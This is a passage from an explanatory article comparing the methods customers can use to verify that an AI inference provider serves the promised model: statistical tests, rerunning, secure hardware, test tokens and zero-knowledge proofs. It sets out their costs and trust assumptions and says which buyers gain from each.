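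A server that falsifies the scores at one of the 103 positions escapes detection 97 per cent of the time. It saves almost no computation that way, and because it can't read the prompt, it would struggle to steer the answer towards anything useful. The method is therefore good at detecting when a server has substituted a model that needs less computation, but it offers little protection for any single token.

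The weights have to be public, and someone trustworthy has to prepare the list of correct scores. The three extra tokens add almost no computation, but private inference itself is much slower than ordinary inference. On a single pass of Llama 2 7B, a variant of the protocol using one private inference method was about 15 times as fast as the zero-knowledge prover that Pal and colleagues compared it with. That prover predates FlashProve, so the advantage may no longer exist. The check makes most sense for customers who already pay for private inference to protect their prompts.

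### The methods side by side

| Method | What the customer must trust | Extra cost | Are the weights secret? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | The reference model or endpoint | From under a cent to about a dollar per audit | Yes | Occasional swaps, quantised versions, providers that recognise the test |
| Rerunning | At least one honest checker | About 1 per cent of generation for each check, according to VeriLLM | Not from the checkers | Changes within the rounding margin |
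| Secure hardware | The manufacturer and whoever has access to the server | About 3 per cent of output under heavy load | Yes | Reports signed with a stolen key |
| Test tokens | The list of correct scores and the privacy method | Three tokens, plus private inference | No | False scores at a few positions |
| zk-SNARK | The cryptography, circuit and verifier | About 0.3 to 0.9 seconds of proving per token for GPT-2 or Gemma 3 on a CPU | Yes | Anything outside the proved statement |

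Customers pay for statistical tests, while providers pay for secure hardware or proofs and have to agree to use them. This largely explains why all the evidence about commercial endpoints comes from statistical tests.

### Proofs in use by December 2026

No commercial language-model service is known to send its customers zero-knowledge proofs with ordinary answers. Anthropic's FlashProve is a prototype, and the published results for Attestable's system are speed tests.

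The largest published total is Lagrange Labs' figure of more than 12 million proofs for DeepProve. It covers all uses of the system, which can prove small classifiers as well as language models. If every proof had been for a 200-token GPT-2 text, one machine would have needed about 26 years at DeepProve's best single-machine rate. If they had all been for a tiny network like the one South and colleagues tested, at 0.3 seconds each, it would have needed about six weeks. A company with many machines could have done either, so we can infer from the total that people run the software a great deal, but not how many language-model answers it has proved. Even a large number of proofs for language-model answers would not show that paying customers had asked for them or checked them.

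### Which buyers would gain from a proof

Much of the evidence of substitution comes from resellers, but a zk-SNARK adds little for their customers. A reseller of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so the developer would have to make the proof. But a customer who trusts the developer needs only a digital signature. The developer could sign the model's name and hashes of the prompt and answer, and the customer could check that the hashes match the prompt they sent and the answer they received. This takes a tiny fraction of a second and would also show whether the reseller had added instructions to the prompt.

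A customer who rents an open model from a hosting company can test its outputs for less than a dollar and have someone rerun a sample of the answers. These checks are enough to support the claim that the host generally serves the right model. A proof is more useful if a particular answer matters and the customer has no hardware to rerun it, or if several parties need to check it later without relying on the same auditor. The host would have to serve the integer version of the model for this to work reliably.

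A zk-SNARK is most useful when a customer uses a closed model and doubts the developer. In that case, an output test has no independent reference, outsiders can't rerun the model, and the developer may control the secure hardware. If a hospital is allowed to use only a version approved by a government institute, for example, proofs could tie each answer to the weights the institute tested. If the developer is willing to give the institute a copy, the institute could instead check a random sample of answers by rerunning the model, with much less computation, but the hospital would have to trust the institute's result.
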